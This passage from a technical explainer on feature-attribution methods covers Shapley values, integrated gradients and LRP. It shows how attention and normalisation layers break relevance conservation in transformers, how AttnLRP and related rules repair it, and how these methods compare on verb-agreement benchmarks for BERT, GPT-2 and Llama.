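| Linearity | The scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of the scores for each. |

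Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that if a function depends on only one feature, conservation relative to a baseline and the dummy condition together give that feature the whole difference $f(x)-f(x')$ and the others zero. Linearity extends this to sums of such functions, so every method that meets all three conditions gives the same scores for $x_1^2+3x_2$. These methods can disagree only about interactions. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the three conditions allow any pair of scores that adds up to 1, such as $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. Adding symmetry leaves only $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

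The Shapley value applies this reasoning to any number of features. It starts from a function $v(S)$, the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and gives feature $i$ the score

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features. The bracket is the change in output when $i$ joins the features in $S$. Its weight is the probability that exactly those features come before $i$ in a random order.

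*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) states that the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies conservation, linearity, the dummy condition and anonymity (a form of symmetry). The proof uses AND functions, each of which equals 1 if all the features in a particular group are present and 0 otherwise. Features outside the group are dummies and get zero, so the features inside, which are interchangeable, share the 1 equally. Every $v$ with $v(\emptyset)=0$ is a weighted sum of AND functions, so linearity determines its scores too.

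For the example network with $b=-1$ and a zero baseline, the output is $-2$ with only $x_1$ present, 2 with only $x_2$, and 3 with both. As a sum of AND functions, this is

$$v=-2\,[x_1\text{ present}]+2\,[x_2\text{ present}]+3\,[\text{both present}].$$

Each feature keeps its own term and gets half of the last one, so the scores are $(-2+\tfrac32,\;2+\tfrac32)=(-\tfrac12,\tfrac72)$.

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, a widely used version of the Shapley value, claimed that they did not need symmetry because their consistency axiom implied it. Consistency means that a feature's score may not fall if its contribution to every set of features stays the same or grows. Van Batenburg (2025) refutes this claim with a counterexample in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. Without symmetry, a method could add the features in one fixed order and still meet the other axioms,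 but the example network's scores would then depend on that order, just as path scores depend on the path.

### How to remove a feature

The uniqueness theorem takes $v$ as given, but a neural network cannot run with an input missing, so someone has to decide what "only the features in $S$ are present" means. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares three options: replace the missing features with baseline values, average the output over many baselines drawn from data, or average the output over the data points that share the input's values for the features in $S$. The paper argues that these options give such different results that the uniqueness theorem loses its meaning.

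The third option can violate the dummy condition. Suppose the model computes $y^2$ and ignores $x$. In the data, $x=5$ occurs only together with $y=5$, which is very rare, and the average output is about 2.5. For the input $(5,5)$, knowing either value is enough to determine the output of 25. The Shapley value therefore splits the 22.5 difference from the average equally, and $x$ gets 11.25 although the model never uses it. The axioms hold for $v$ but not for the model. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem with a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features. The third option gave nonzero scores to the seven unused features, while a fixed baseline gave them zero.

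This matters when someone checks whether a loan model uses a protected attribute. A nonzero score could mean that the model uses the attribute, or only that the attribute correlates with something the model uses.

### What the scores add up to

The total that the scores must add up to is also a choice. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that conserving $f(x)$ itself contradicts the dummy condition. A function that always outputs 5 depends on no feature, so the dummy condition requires every score to be zero, but conservation requires the scores to add up to 5. Subtracting the output at a baseline or reporting the 5 as a separate bias term removes the contradiction.

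Even the sign of a score can depend on the output scale. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the signs and the most important feature could differ depending on whether they explained a model's probability, its log-odds or its final decision. The sign can change even with a single feature. Suppose the log-odds are 0 for 80% of people and 10 for the other 20%, so the average is 2. Someone with log-odds of 1 is below average, so the feature's score is $-1$. The average probability is 0.60 and this person's is 0.73, so the score for probability is $+0.13$, although both scores conserve their totals exactly.

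A *contrastive* target is the difference between two logits. Consider a language model that completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". The following numbers are invented:

| Token | Relevance for "Sydney" | Relevance for "Canberra" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| "Australia" | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 1 |

"Capital" raises the logit of "Sydney", but it raises the logit of "Canberra" more, so it counts against the model's choice. Most of the relevance in the first two columns reflects what the answers have in common, such as being Australian cities, and the subtraction removes it. For gradient × input, integrated gradients, and LRP with LRP-0 in the last layer, contrastive scores are exactly the difference between the two answers' scores. They would change if the alternative were a different city, such as "Melbourne".

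*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used contrastive targets to study the errors of small language models on standard benchmarks. Tan and colleagues compared the first wrong token with an alternative that put the model back on a correct path, and found a suitable pair for 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. The scores were informative in some cases but not in others. They chose a variant of LRP that relaxes strict conservation because it is more *faithful*, meaning that its scores better match what the model uses.

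### Complete scores and local slopes

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that one set of input scores cannot meet two reasonable demands at once. Their theorem concerns piecewise linear functions, which include ReLU networks. On each piece, the function has the form $w\cdot x+b$. The demands are:

- completeness, in the weak sense that one can recover $f(x)$ from the scores and the input;
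- *weak dependence*, which means that the scores stay the same everywhere on a linear piece and depend only on that piece's $w$ and $b$.

The proof works by counting parameters. With $D$ features, a linear piece has $D$ weights and one bias, so $D$ scores must describe $D+1$ numbers. Two different functions will therefore have the same scores on a piece. But if the scores and the input determined the output, the two functions would have to be equal there. The argument also requires the scores to vary continuously with the parameters, because otherwise a single score could encode two numbers. A version with a baseline works similarly. The result does not apply to networks without biases or, in the baseline version, when the input and the baseline are on the same piece.

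Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and deep Taylor decomposition aim for completeness and give up weak dependence, while the plain gradient does the reverse. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the cost with a function that equals $x_1+3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1+x_2$ when both are greater than 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives

- $(2.5,\,3.5)$ at $(1.5,\,1.5)$;
- $(4,\,4)$ at $(2,\,2)$;
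- $(10,\,6)$ at $(4,\,4)$.

The slope for $x_1$ is three times the slope for $x_2$ at all three points, yet the ranking of the features reverses. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive, but it is less so if the goal is to measure contributions, because most of the line from zero to $(1.5,\,1.5)$ runs through the region where $x_2$ has the larger slope. The theorem is best read as a proof that sensitivity and contribution are separate quantities, and that one number per feature cannot capture both.

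Srinivas and Fleuret's remedy is to report the gradient together with a term for every bias, using the exact identity for ReLU networks from the previous section. These *full-gradients* are constant on each linear piece and recover the output. The averages stored by batch normalisation also act as biases, and are often much larger than the explicit ones. For convolutional networks, Srinivas and Fleuret take absolute values of the bias terms, rescale them and add them into a single heatmap, FullGrad. They acknowledge that this heatmap is only approximate and that the theorem applies to it again.

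### When scores are no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study what a user can infer from a feature's score about the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether the output would rise or fall if the feature increased slightly. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

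Three functions of one feature, with the input at 1 and the baseline at 0, contain the main idea of the proof:

| Function | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | Near 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | rises | 1 |
| $2x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$ | 0 | 1 | is flat | 1 |
| $3x-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$ | 0 | 1 | falls | 1 |

Completeness forces the same score in all three cases. In general, one can fix any behaviour near the input and then change the function farther away until the average over the baseline produces any desired score. This requires that some of the baseline lie outside the neighbourhood where the behaviour is fixed, and that the model class be rich enough to contain the changed functions, as it is for reasonably large ReLU networks.

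Suppose a user must decide from the score alone whether the function rises or falls. Let $p$ be the user's probability of answering correctly on the worst-case rising function, and $q$ the same for the worst-case falling function. The theorem implies that $p+q\le 1$, and a coin toss achieves $p+q=1$.

This result covers the worst case, and the scores may do better on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, three local methods sometimes did much better: the gradient, SmoothGrad, and LIME, which fits a linear model to outputs near the input. On images, no method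 clearly beat guessing.

The theorem does not cover these local methods, and for small enough changes the gradient provably gives the right answer. LRP also falls outside the theorem's definition, because it conserves $f(x)$ rather than a difference from a baseline. For the three functions in the table above, LRP-0 with separate bias terms gives the input scores of 1, 0 and $-1$, and the biases scores of 0, 1 and 2. Reporting the biases, as Srinivas and Fleuret recommend, therefore distinguishes these functions, which integrated gradients cannot do.

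How much this limits a method depends on how curved the model is. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider methods that satisfy conservation, linearity and the dummy condition, and whose scores change only slightly when the model changes slightly. They prove that, for a smooth and nearly linear model, the scores from any such method stay close to the gradient times the distance from the baseline. The scores do show the slopes of such a model. But the bound grows with the curvature and the number of features, so it is weak for a deep network with many inputs.

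Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task before querying the model directly. For example, to find out whether a classifier uses a watermark on an X-ray, one can change the watermark and observe the output. For ten pixels and a function that cannot change too steeply, they estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a 1% change in output with over 90% probability. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so the method works best for narrow questions.

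### A share is not the effect of removal

The theorem concerns small changes, but removing a feature altogether is also different from subtracting its share. An AND function and an OR function of two features show this at $(1,1)$, where both output 1. With a zero baseline, the Shapley value is the same for both:

| Function | Scores | Output without $x_1$ | Effect of removing $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
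| AND: $x_1x_2$ | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | 0 | 1 |
| OR: $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | 1 | 0 |

Integrated gradients also gives each feature one half for both AND and OR, although both features are necessary for AND and either one is sufficient for OR. A score of one half doesn't distinguish these cases because it averages the effect of adding the feature to an empty input and the effect of removing it from the full one.

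Similarly, a film review might contain two words of praise, each with a positive share of the score. Deleting one word changes nothing if either is enough for a positive verdict, but removes the whole score if both are needed. Neither result shows that the shares were wrong.

A correct share of the output also describes only the model, not the world. Suppose $x_1$ is a signal plus noise, $x_2$ is the noise alone, and the model computes $x_1-x_2$. With a signal of 1 and noise of 2, the input is $(3,2)$ and the scores are $(3,-2)$. The second feature has no statistical association with the signal, but the model needs it to cancel the noise. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises LRP, integrated gradients and Shapley values for giving relevance to such *suppressor variables*. The criticism is fair when a doctor uses the scores to look for signs of a disease, but the negative score is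 correct as a description of what the model computes.

### What conservation is good for

Conservation gives scores a unit, so a relevance of 2 in a logit of 5 has a definite size, unlike the brightness of a rescaled heatmap. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* relies on this to explain predictions of risk during surgery. Each signal, such as a patient's heart rate, enters the model as many features, and the paper sums their scores into one score for the signal. Averaging them would break conservation and put signals with different numbers of features on different scales.

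However, summing the contributions of a group of features still gives only the group's share of the output, which can differ from the effect of removing the group. In an AND function of three features, each feature gets a third of the output, so any two together get two thirds, but removing those two would reduce the output to zero.

Checking whether the contributions add up to the right total can reveal an integral with too few steps, a layer that fails to conserve relevance, or an error in the code. The check takes little compute and needs no labelled data, but a rule that conserves the total while dividing it among the wrong inputs will pass.

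## How do attention and normalisation break conservation, and how is it repaired?

In a transformer, the gradient × input scores can have a sum that is far from the logit or even has the opposite sign. Ali and colleagues traced the problem to attention heads and normalisation layers. They repair it by treating some of the numbers computed in these layers as constants. This restores conservation but leaves part of the model's behaviour out of the explanation.

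### What the two layers compute

An attention head multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to get the token's *query*, *key* and *value*. To update one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every token it may use. These products, after a fixed rescaling, are the attention scores $q_i$. The softmax turns them into attention weights $p_i$, which are positive and sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. A token can therefore influence the output through its value, or by changing the weights through its key or query.

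*LayerNorm* standardises a vector by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$y_i=\frac{x_i-\mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\varepsilon}}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero and is unrelated to the epsilon rule of LRP. A learned scale and shift usually follow. The Llama models use a variant called RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

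### The extra term in attention

Ali and colleagues leave out the value matrix, since one can treat it as a separate linear layer, so the head's output at one position is $y=\sum_i p_ix_i$. Let $x'$ be the vector that supplies the query. They prove that gradient × input then gives

$$\sum_i R(x_i)+R(x')=R(y)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(q,x)^\top\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}.$$

The covariance treats the attention weights as probabilities. It measures whether tokens with high scores also have large values, and the gradient picks out the direction that matters for the logit. Conservation holds only if this term is zero, which is unlikely because the scores are themselves computed from the tokens. (The proposition assumes that the scores and tokens have mean zero. This is unnecessary, because both extra terms in the general formula in the paper's appendix equal the covariance whatever the means are.)

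An example with single numbers instead of vectors shows where the extra relevance comes from. Suppose the head attends to two tokens, 2 and 0, and the query comes from a third token, 1. Each score is the query times the token, so the scores are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is $0.88\cdot 2=1.76$. Gradient × input then works backwards in three steps:

1. The output is a product of a weight and a value, and gradient × input gives each factor of a product the full relevance. The value and the weight therefore each receive 1.76, and the total doubles to 3.52.
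2. The softmax passes only 0.42 of the weight's relevance back to the attention score.
3. The attention score is a product of a key and a query, so each of them receives the full 0.42.

The scores add up to $1.76+0.42+0.42=2.60$, which exceeds the output of 1.76 by twice the covariance (0.42). If the query token is $-1$ instead, the two weights swap, the output falls to 0.24, and the covariance becomes $-0.42$. The scores then add up to $-0.60$, although the output is positive.

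### The collapse in LayerNorm

For LayerNorm, Ali and colleagues prove that

$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}(x)}\right)\sum_i R(y_i).$$

With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon=0.00001$, the factor in brackets is about 0.00001, so a total relevance of 10 shrinks to 0.0001. This happens because doubling a vector also doubles its standard deviation, which leaves the normalised vector almost unchanged. The gradient therefore has almost no component along the input, so multiplying each input entry by its gradient and adding the results gives nearly zero.

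The individual scores need not be small. For example, dividing the vector $(3,4)$ by its length, 5, gives a first entry of 0.6. (RMSNorm does the same up to a constant factor.) To explain that entry, gradient × input assigns the two inputs scores of 0.384 and $-0.384$, which cancel exactly.

Skip connections carry some relevance around the normalisation inside each block. But GPT-2 and Llama normalise again just before the output weights, and no skip connection bypasses that step, so the total relevance that reaches the layers below is close to zero. The covariance terms of the attention heads can then dominate the total at the input.

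### Holding the weights and the scale constant

Ali and colleagues propose to compute the attention weights and the standard deviations as usual, and then to treat them as fixed numbers during the explanation. The head is then a linear layer with weights $p_i$, and the basic LRP rule applies:

$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{h}x_{h}\,p_{hj}}\,R(y_j),$$

where $j$ runs over the positions that the head updates. LayerNorm also becomes linear, because the only remaining operations are subtracting a mean and multiplying by a constant. The constant cancels between the numerator and the denominator of the rule.

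Both rules conserve relevance by construction. In the attention example, the token 2 now receives the whole 1.76. In the normalisation example, the first entry scores 0.6 and the second scores 0.

No special software is necessary. Libraries for automatic differentiation have a command, `detach`, which keeps a number's value but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. One rewrites the head as

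$$y_j=\sum_i x_i\,[p_{ij}]_{\text{detach}},$$

detaches the denominator of LayerNorm in the same way, and runs ordinary gradient × input. The model's predictions do not change. The result is LRP because gradient × input and LRP-0 agree on linear layers. It also takes less time, since the backward pass has fewer operations to differentiate. Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per film-review sentence, compared with 0.017 for unmodified gradient × input.

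Ali and colleagues checked conservation by plotting the sum of the scores against the model's output for two transformers, one that classified film reviews and one that recognised handwritten digits from image patches. When they treated the attention weights and the normalisation's scaling factor as constants, the sums followed the output closely. They think biases in the linear layers caused the small remaining gaps. With gradient × input, the sums for the digit model were almost anticorrelated with the output. Since the new rules conserve relevance by design, the plots mainly confirm that attention and normalisation were the important sources of error in these models.

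In the paper's two perturbation tests on film reviews, the normalisation rule alone achieved most of the improvement that both rules achieved together (59% to 98%, depending on the test and dataset).

Activation functions can break conservation too. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. Gradient × input multiplies relevance by about 1.29 at a GELU neuron with an input of 1, and by about $-0.52$ at one with an input of $-1$. LRP avoids this by passing relevance unchanged from the neuron's output to its input. Arras and colleagues note that early implementations for transformers, including that of Ali and colleagues, omitted this rule, and that the first implementation for a complete transformer they know of dates from 2023.

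### What the constants leave out

If the attention weights are treated as constants, the queries and keys receive no relevance. The explanation then covers what a head copied from each token, but not why it attended to that token. In the example, the query token scores zero, although changing it from 1 to $-1$ lowers the output from 1.76 to 0.24.

This matters for language models because many attention heads retrieve information. When a model answers a question about a passage, the words of the question may affect the answer mostly by directing attention to the right sentence. A method that holds the attention weights constant assigns those words no relevance for this effect. ALTI-Logit and DecompX also hold the weights constant, so they have the same gap.

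The normalisation rule ignores the smaller effect that each entry has on the others by changing the vector's length. In the vector $(3,4)$, the second entry reduces the normalised first entry from 1 to 0.6, yet the rule gives the second entry a score of zero for this effect.

The argument for accepting these losses is partly practical, since the rules have no parameters to choose and conserve the logit apart from biases. They also resemble the treatment of gates in recurrent networks, where giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate worked best in earlier tests. An attention weight acts like a gate on a value, but this similarity does not show that the weight's relevance is unimportant.

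### AttnLRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, keep the normalisation rule but let relevance flow into the attention weights. They split the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. For an attention weight $p_{ij}$, the value $v_{ia}$ and the head's output $y_{ja}$, where $a$ numbers the entries of the vectors, the weight receives

$$R(p_{ij})=\sum_a\frac{p_{ij}\,v_{ia}}{2\,y_{ja}}\,R(y_{ja}),$$

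apart from a small stabiliser in the denominator. The value receives the same terms, summed over the positions $j$ instead. The factor of 2 prevents the doubling that occurs with gradient × input, so this step conserves relevance exactly.

The equal split can be justified as the Shapley value of a product when the baseline is zero. A zero baseline is natural for a value vector but strange for a set of attention weights, because the weights always add up to 1.

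At the softmax, AttnLRP uses gradient × input. If $R(p_i)$ is the relevance of a weight, the attention score behind it receives

$$R(q_i)=q_i\Bigl(R(p_i)-p_i\sum_k R(p_k)\Bigr).$$

These amounts generally do not add up to the relevance that reached the weights, so AttnLRP does not strictly conserve relevance at this step. Achtibat and colleagues argue that it should not, because part of the softmax output does not come from the scores. When all $N$ scores are zero, the softmax still outputs $1/N$ for each token, as if it had a built-in bias. They attribute the missing relevance to this bias, just as LRP-0 lets the bias of a linear layer absorb relevance.

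Insisting on conservation can produce very large relevances. Suppose a rule passes the relevance of each attention weight straight to its score, and one score is 0.001, the sum of contributions 1 and $-0.999$. If this score has a relevance of 0.5, splitting it in proportion to the contributions gives them 500 and $-499.5$. Spreading the built-in bias equally over the scores carries the same risk, because a score near zero can still receive substantial relevance. The AttnLRP rule avoids the problem by including the score as a factor, so a tiny score gets a tiny relevance.

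Achtibat and colleagues illustrate this with a model answering a question about a 1922 expedition from an article on Mount Everest. The two rules that enforce conservation produced relevances with magnitudes up to about $10^{15}$, and their heatmaps looked like random noise. With AttnLRP and with constant attention weights, the relevances stayed between $-4$ and 4. The constant-weights heatmap put much of its relevance on the marker at the start of the text, whereas AttnLRP highlighted the correct answer most strongly. The example shows the instability clearly, but one passage is little evidence of which stable rule is more accurate.

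The three methods give the following scores for the head with tokens 2 and 0 and a query token of 1. The head's output is 1.76, and token 0 scores zero under all three methods.

| Method | Attended token | Query token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.18 | 0.42 | 2.60 |
| Constant attention weights | 1.76 | 0 | 1.76 |
| AttnLRP | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.09 |

AttnLRP gives the query token some credit, but 0.67 of the output is missing. If both scores were zero, the weight on token 2 would be 0.5, which accounts for 0.50 of the missing relevance. The remaining 0.17 is error from the linear approximation to the softmax, so the bias argument explains most of the missing relevance in this example, but not all.

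The approximation is worst for a head that puts almost all its attention on one token. If the query token is 5, the scores are 10 and 0, and almost all the weight falls on the token 2. The softmax is nearly flat at this point, so its gradient is close to zero. Half of the output of 2 goes to the value, and almost all of the other half is lost. A query that completely determines the attention pattern therefore gets practically no relevance, which is the same weakness that gradient × input has on other flat functions. Because the head passes on only half of its relevance, the inputs also receive less through it than through a skip connection that contributes the same amount.

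Treating attention weights as constants is preferable if the scores must add up to the logit. AttnLRP is better for studying the neurons that produce queries and keys, because the constant-weight rule assigns them no relevance. Arras and colleagues found AttnLRP more accurate on BERT and Llama 3 but less accurate on GPT-2, so neither rule is consistently more accurate.

Both methods treat normalisation the same way, and Achtibat and colleagues derive this treatment from a Taylor expansion at the zero vector. We do not think the derivation adds much support. With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon=0.00001$, the slope at zero is about 316 times too steep to describe the layer at its actual input. The derivation reaches the right rule only because it then drops the constant term and rescales the result.

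### A faster implementation

Achtibat and colleagues released software that replaces the backward pass of each layer with explicit LRP formulas. Arras and colleagues show that the detach trick also works for AttnLRP. One changes a few layers so that their outputs stay the same but their gradients differ, and then runs gradient × input. Square brackets mark the detached parts:

| Layer | Altered form | What happens to the relevance |
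|---|---|---|
| Product $pv$, constant weights | $[p]\,v$ | All of it goes to $v$ |
| Product $pv$, AttnLRP | $\tfrac12pv+[\tfrac12pv]$ | Half goes to each factor |
| LayerNorm | $(x_i-\mathrm{mean}(x))\,/\,[\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\varepsilon}]$ | The layer acts as a linear layer |
| Activation $\phi(z)$ | $z\,[\phi(z)/z]$ | All of it goes to $z$ |
| Softmax, AttnLRP | No change | Gradient × input |

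In the half-and-half product, the two halves add up to $pv$, so the forward pass is unaffected. The backward pass differentiates only the half that is not detached, so both derivatives, and hence both scores, are half their usual size.

This scheme leaves linear layers unchanged and removes the formulas that divide by a neuron's sum, along with the stabiliser they require. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ also fits the scheme, but it requires changing the linear layers too.

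Arras and colleagues timed their version of AttnLRP against the original software on two types of GPU, using the first 1,000 sentences of their test set. The median speed-up was 1.83 to 1.98 times on BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 times on Llama-3.2-1B.

### Relevance for positions

A transformer also needs information about word order, and the rules so far do not measure how much of the output depends on it. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that attribution to positions is what explanations of transformers have been missing.

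In BERT and GPT-2, the input vector for a token is the sum of its embedding and a learned position vector. Because addition is linear, relevance can be divided between the two. Suppose the embedding is $(3,0)$, the position vector is $(0,-1)$, and the gradient with respect to their sum is $(1,2)$. Taking the dot product of each vector with the gradient gives the embedding a score of 3 and the position a score of $-2$. Ali and colleagues used the sum as the input in their conservation check, which would give this token a single score of 1 and hide the fact that the two contributions have opposite signs.

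Llama and many other recent models use *rotary* encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. These encodings add no position vector that could receive relevance. A method that treats the attention weights as constants passes no relevance back to the rotation. AttnLRP does pass relevance through it, but treats the rotation as a fixed linear map, so all of that relevance goes to the token's own query or key. Without an additional rule, neither method can assign any of the output to position, even for a head that uses position to always attend to the previous word.

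### Gated layers, experts and state-space models

Newer architectures multiply activations in more places. Llama's MLP blocks, for example, multiply one set of activations by another that acts as a gate. LRP can give all the relevance to the gated activations or split it equally between the two sets, as it can with an attention weight and a value. Without one of these rules, the relevance that passes through the product doubles in every such block.

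A mixture-of-experts model such as Mixtral has several alternative MLPs, called experts, in each layer. A small network called a router selects a few experts for each token, and a softmax sets their weights. The weighted sum of their outputs has the same form as an attention head's output, so the router weights can likewise be treated as constants, which leaves the routing unexplained, or handled with AttnLRP, which assigns it some relevance. Neither approach assigns relevance to leaving out the other experts, because those experts add nothing to the sum. Achtibat and colleagues found that AttnLRP's advantage was much larger on Mixtral than on Flan-T5, which has no experts, and they attribute the difference to the extra softmax and gating.

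State-space models such as Mamba have no attention and instead update a running state word by word, using factors that depend on the input, much like the gates of a recurrent network. According to Arras and colleagues, Rezaei Jafari and co-workers extended LRP to these models in 2024, also by detaching parts of the computation and computing gradient × input.

### Rules for basic operations

Writing new rules for each architecture takes work. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which is meant to avoid this work by defining rules for basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of whole layers. Software for training networks already records these operations in a *computation graph* to calculate gradients. DynamicLRP follows this graph backwards and applies the matching rule at every node.

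The main obstacle is that the graph stores only the values needed for the gradient. The derivative of $a+b$ is 1 for both terms, so an addition node stores neither $a$ nor $b$, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a *promise*, and continues down the graph until it reaches an operation that stored its values. It then recomputes $a$ and $b$ from those values, divides the relevance, and applies the rules for the operations it passed on the way.

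Skip connections can cause deadlocks here. A promise may need a value from one path that the algorithm can reach only after finishing another path, but that other path cannot finish until the promise is resolved. DynamicLRP detects these deadlocks and temporarily leaves the usual order to search ahead.

The method's rules for 47 operations covered 31,440 of the 31,465 nodes in the graphs of 15 models, including Llama, Mamba and a speech recogniser. Of the 25 nodes without a rule, 24 were in Mamba and belonged to a single operation that splits an array. Coverage only means that a node has a rule, not that the resulting scores are good. Lee and Millan Arias tested the quality of the scores on two image models and two text models, but not on Mamba.

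General rules for operations still involve the choices that earlier methods made for layers. For addition, which a transformer performs after every attention and MLP block, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the two terms, as Otsuki and colleagues did for ResNet's skip connections. A block that reduces the sum can then still get positive relevance. On the vision transformer, Lee and Millan Arias chose settings that resemble AttnLRP and sent no relevance through the softmax. DynamicLRP processed 9.7 images per second, compared with 6.0 for the AttnLRP software, but used 1.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 0.96 because it has to keep the whole graph.

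## Which scores hold up better in tests?

Nobody knows the correct shares of a logit in a trained transformer, so researchers test relevance scores indirectly. In one type of test, they change parts of the input in order of their scores and measure the effect on the output. In another, they use a task where they already know which words should matter. In both, LRP and its variants have mostly beaten gradient × input on language models, but the ranking among the decomposition methods depends on the model.

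### Removing tokens in order of relevance

Bach and colleagues first tested heatmaps by altering pixels, and later researchers altered words in the same way. The experimenter ranks tokens by relevance, then deletes them or replaces them with a placeholder. If the scores are faithful, removing the highest-ranked tokens should lower the output quickly, and keeping only those tokens should preserve it. Removing the lowest-ranked tokens should barely change the output.

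The main flaw in these tests is that the altered inputs are unnatural. A film review with half its words replaced by a placeholder is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the text is strange rather than because an important word is missing. The choice of placeholder can also favour one method. For example, replacing embeddings with zeros suits integrated gradients with a zero baseline, which also measures contributions relative to zero.

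These tests also use only the order of the scores. Scores of $(5,1,0)$ and $(2.1,2,1.9)$ for three tokens produce the same result, so the tests cannot show whether the sizes are right or whether the scores add up to the logit. An input's correct share can also differ from the effect of removing it, as in the earlier examples of the AND and OR functions.

### Tasks with a known answer

Subject-verb agreement offers a way to test relevance scores without changing the input. The form of an English verb depends on whether its subject is singular or plural, so when a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", the word "keys" should receive the relevance.

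However, a grammar rule describes the language, not the model. In "These keys to the cabinet", the word "these" is also plural, and a model may well use it. A method that correctly reports this use would get a lower score. Conversely, a rule that always highlighted the first noun in the sentence would score well without using any information from the model.

### ALTI-Logit, LRP and AttnLRP on verb agreement

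Arras and colleagues ran the closest comparison between the two families. They used sentences from Wikipedia with at least one noun of the opposite grammatical number between the subject and the verb, like "cabinet" above, so highlighting the noun nearest the verb misses the subject. They identified the subjects with a parser and kept about 29,000 sentences. GPT-2 and Llama 3 received only the words before the verb, while BERT received the whole sentence with the verb masked. The six models chose the right verb form 92% to 97% of the time, and the comparison covers only these correct predictions.

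Each method explained the logit of the predicted verb form minus the logit of the other form. The *mean reciprocal rank* allows comparison with earlier work. A sentence scores 1 if a subject token has the highest relevance, ½ if the best subject token ranks second, ⅓ if it ranks third, and so on.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT2-small | GPT2-XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
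| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient × input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

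(Random scores do worse on BERT because its inputs average 30 tokens, compared with 11 for the other models. ALTI-Logit has no version for BERT.)

ALTI-Logit, which leaves the output of the MLP blocks undivided, does best on both GPT-2 models. AttnLRP does best on both Llama models, by a wide margin, but on GPT-2 it does worse than even the simpler LRP with constant attention weights. Arras and colleagues cannot explain the reversal, since most components of these models are similar. However, Llama has rotary position encodings, gated MLP blocks and a different normalisation, so comparing finished models cannot isolate the cause. For now, a method's good result on one model family is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

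Gradient × input does no better than random scores on GPT2-small and only slightly better on GPT2-XL and Llama. This fits the earlier analysis, in which attention and normalisation badly break conservation for this method. Surprisingly, the size of the gradient narrowly beats AttnLRP on BERT-base, even though it measures sensitivity and does not decompose the output.

The ranking also depends on the measure. When methods are scored by the fraction of positive relevance that falls on the subject, LRP with constant attention weights is slightly ahead of ALTI-Logit on GPT2-small (0.367 versus 0.342). The highest value for any method and model is 0.407, so even the best heatmaps put most of their positive relevance on other words. Some of that relevance may be noise and some may reflect cues like "these", but the test cannot separate the two. In example heatmaps for Llama, ALTI-Logit also gave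 a lot of relevance to the marker at the start of the text.

Another measure, which counts a token as correct if its relevance is positive inside the subject and zero or negative outside it, turned out to be useless. All the decomposition methods did worse than random scores. Random signs are right half the time, whereas a good method may give positive relevance to many words that contribute only a little. Arras and colleagues conclude that the sign of the relevance need not change at the edge of the subject.

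### What the comparison corrected and left out
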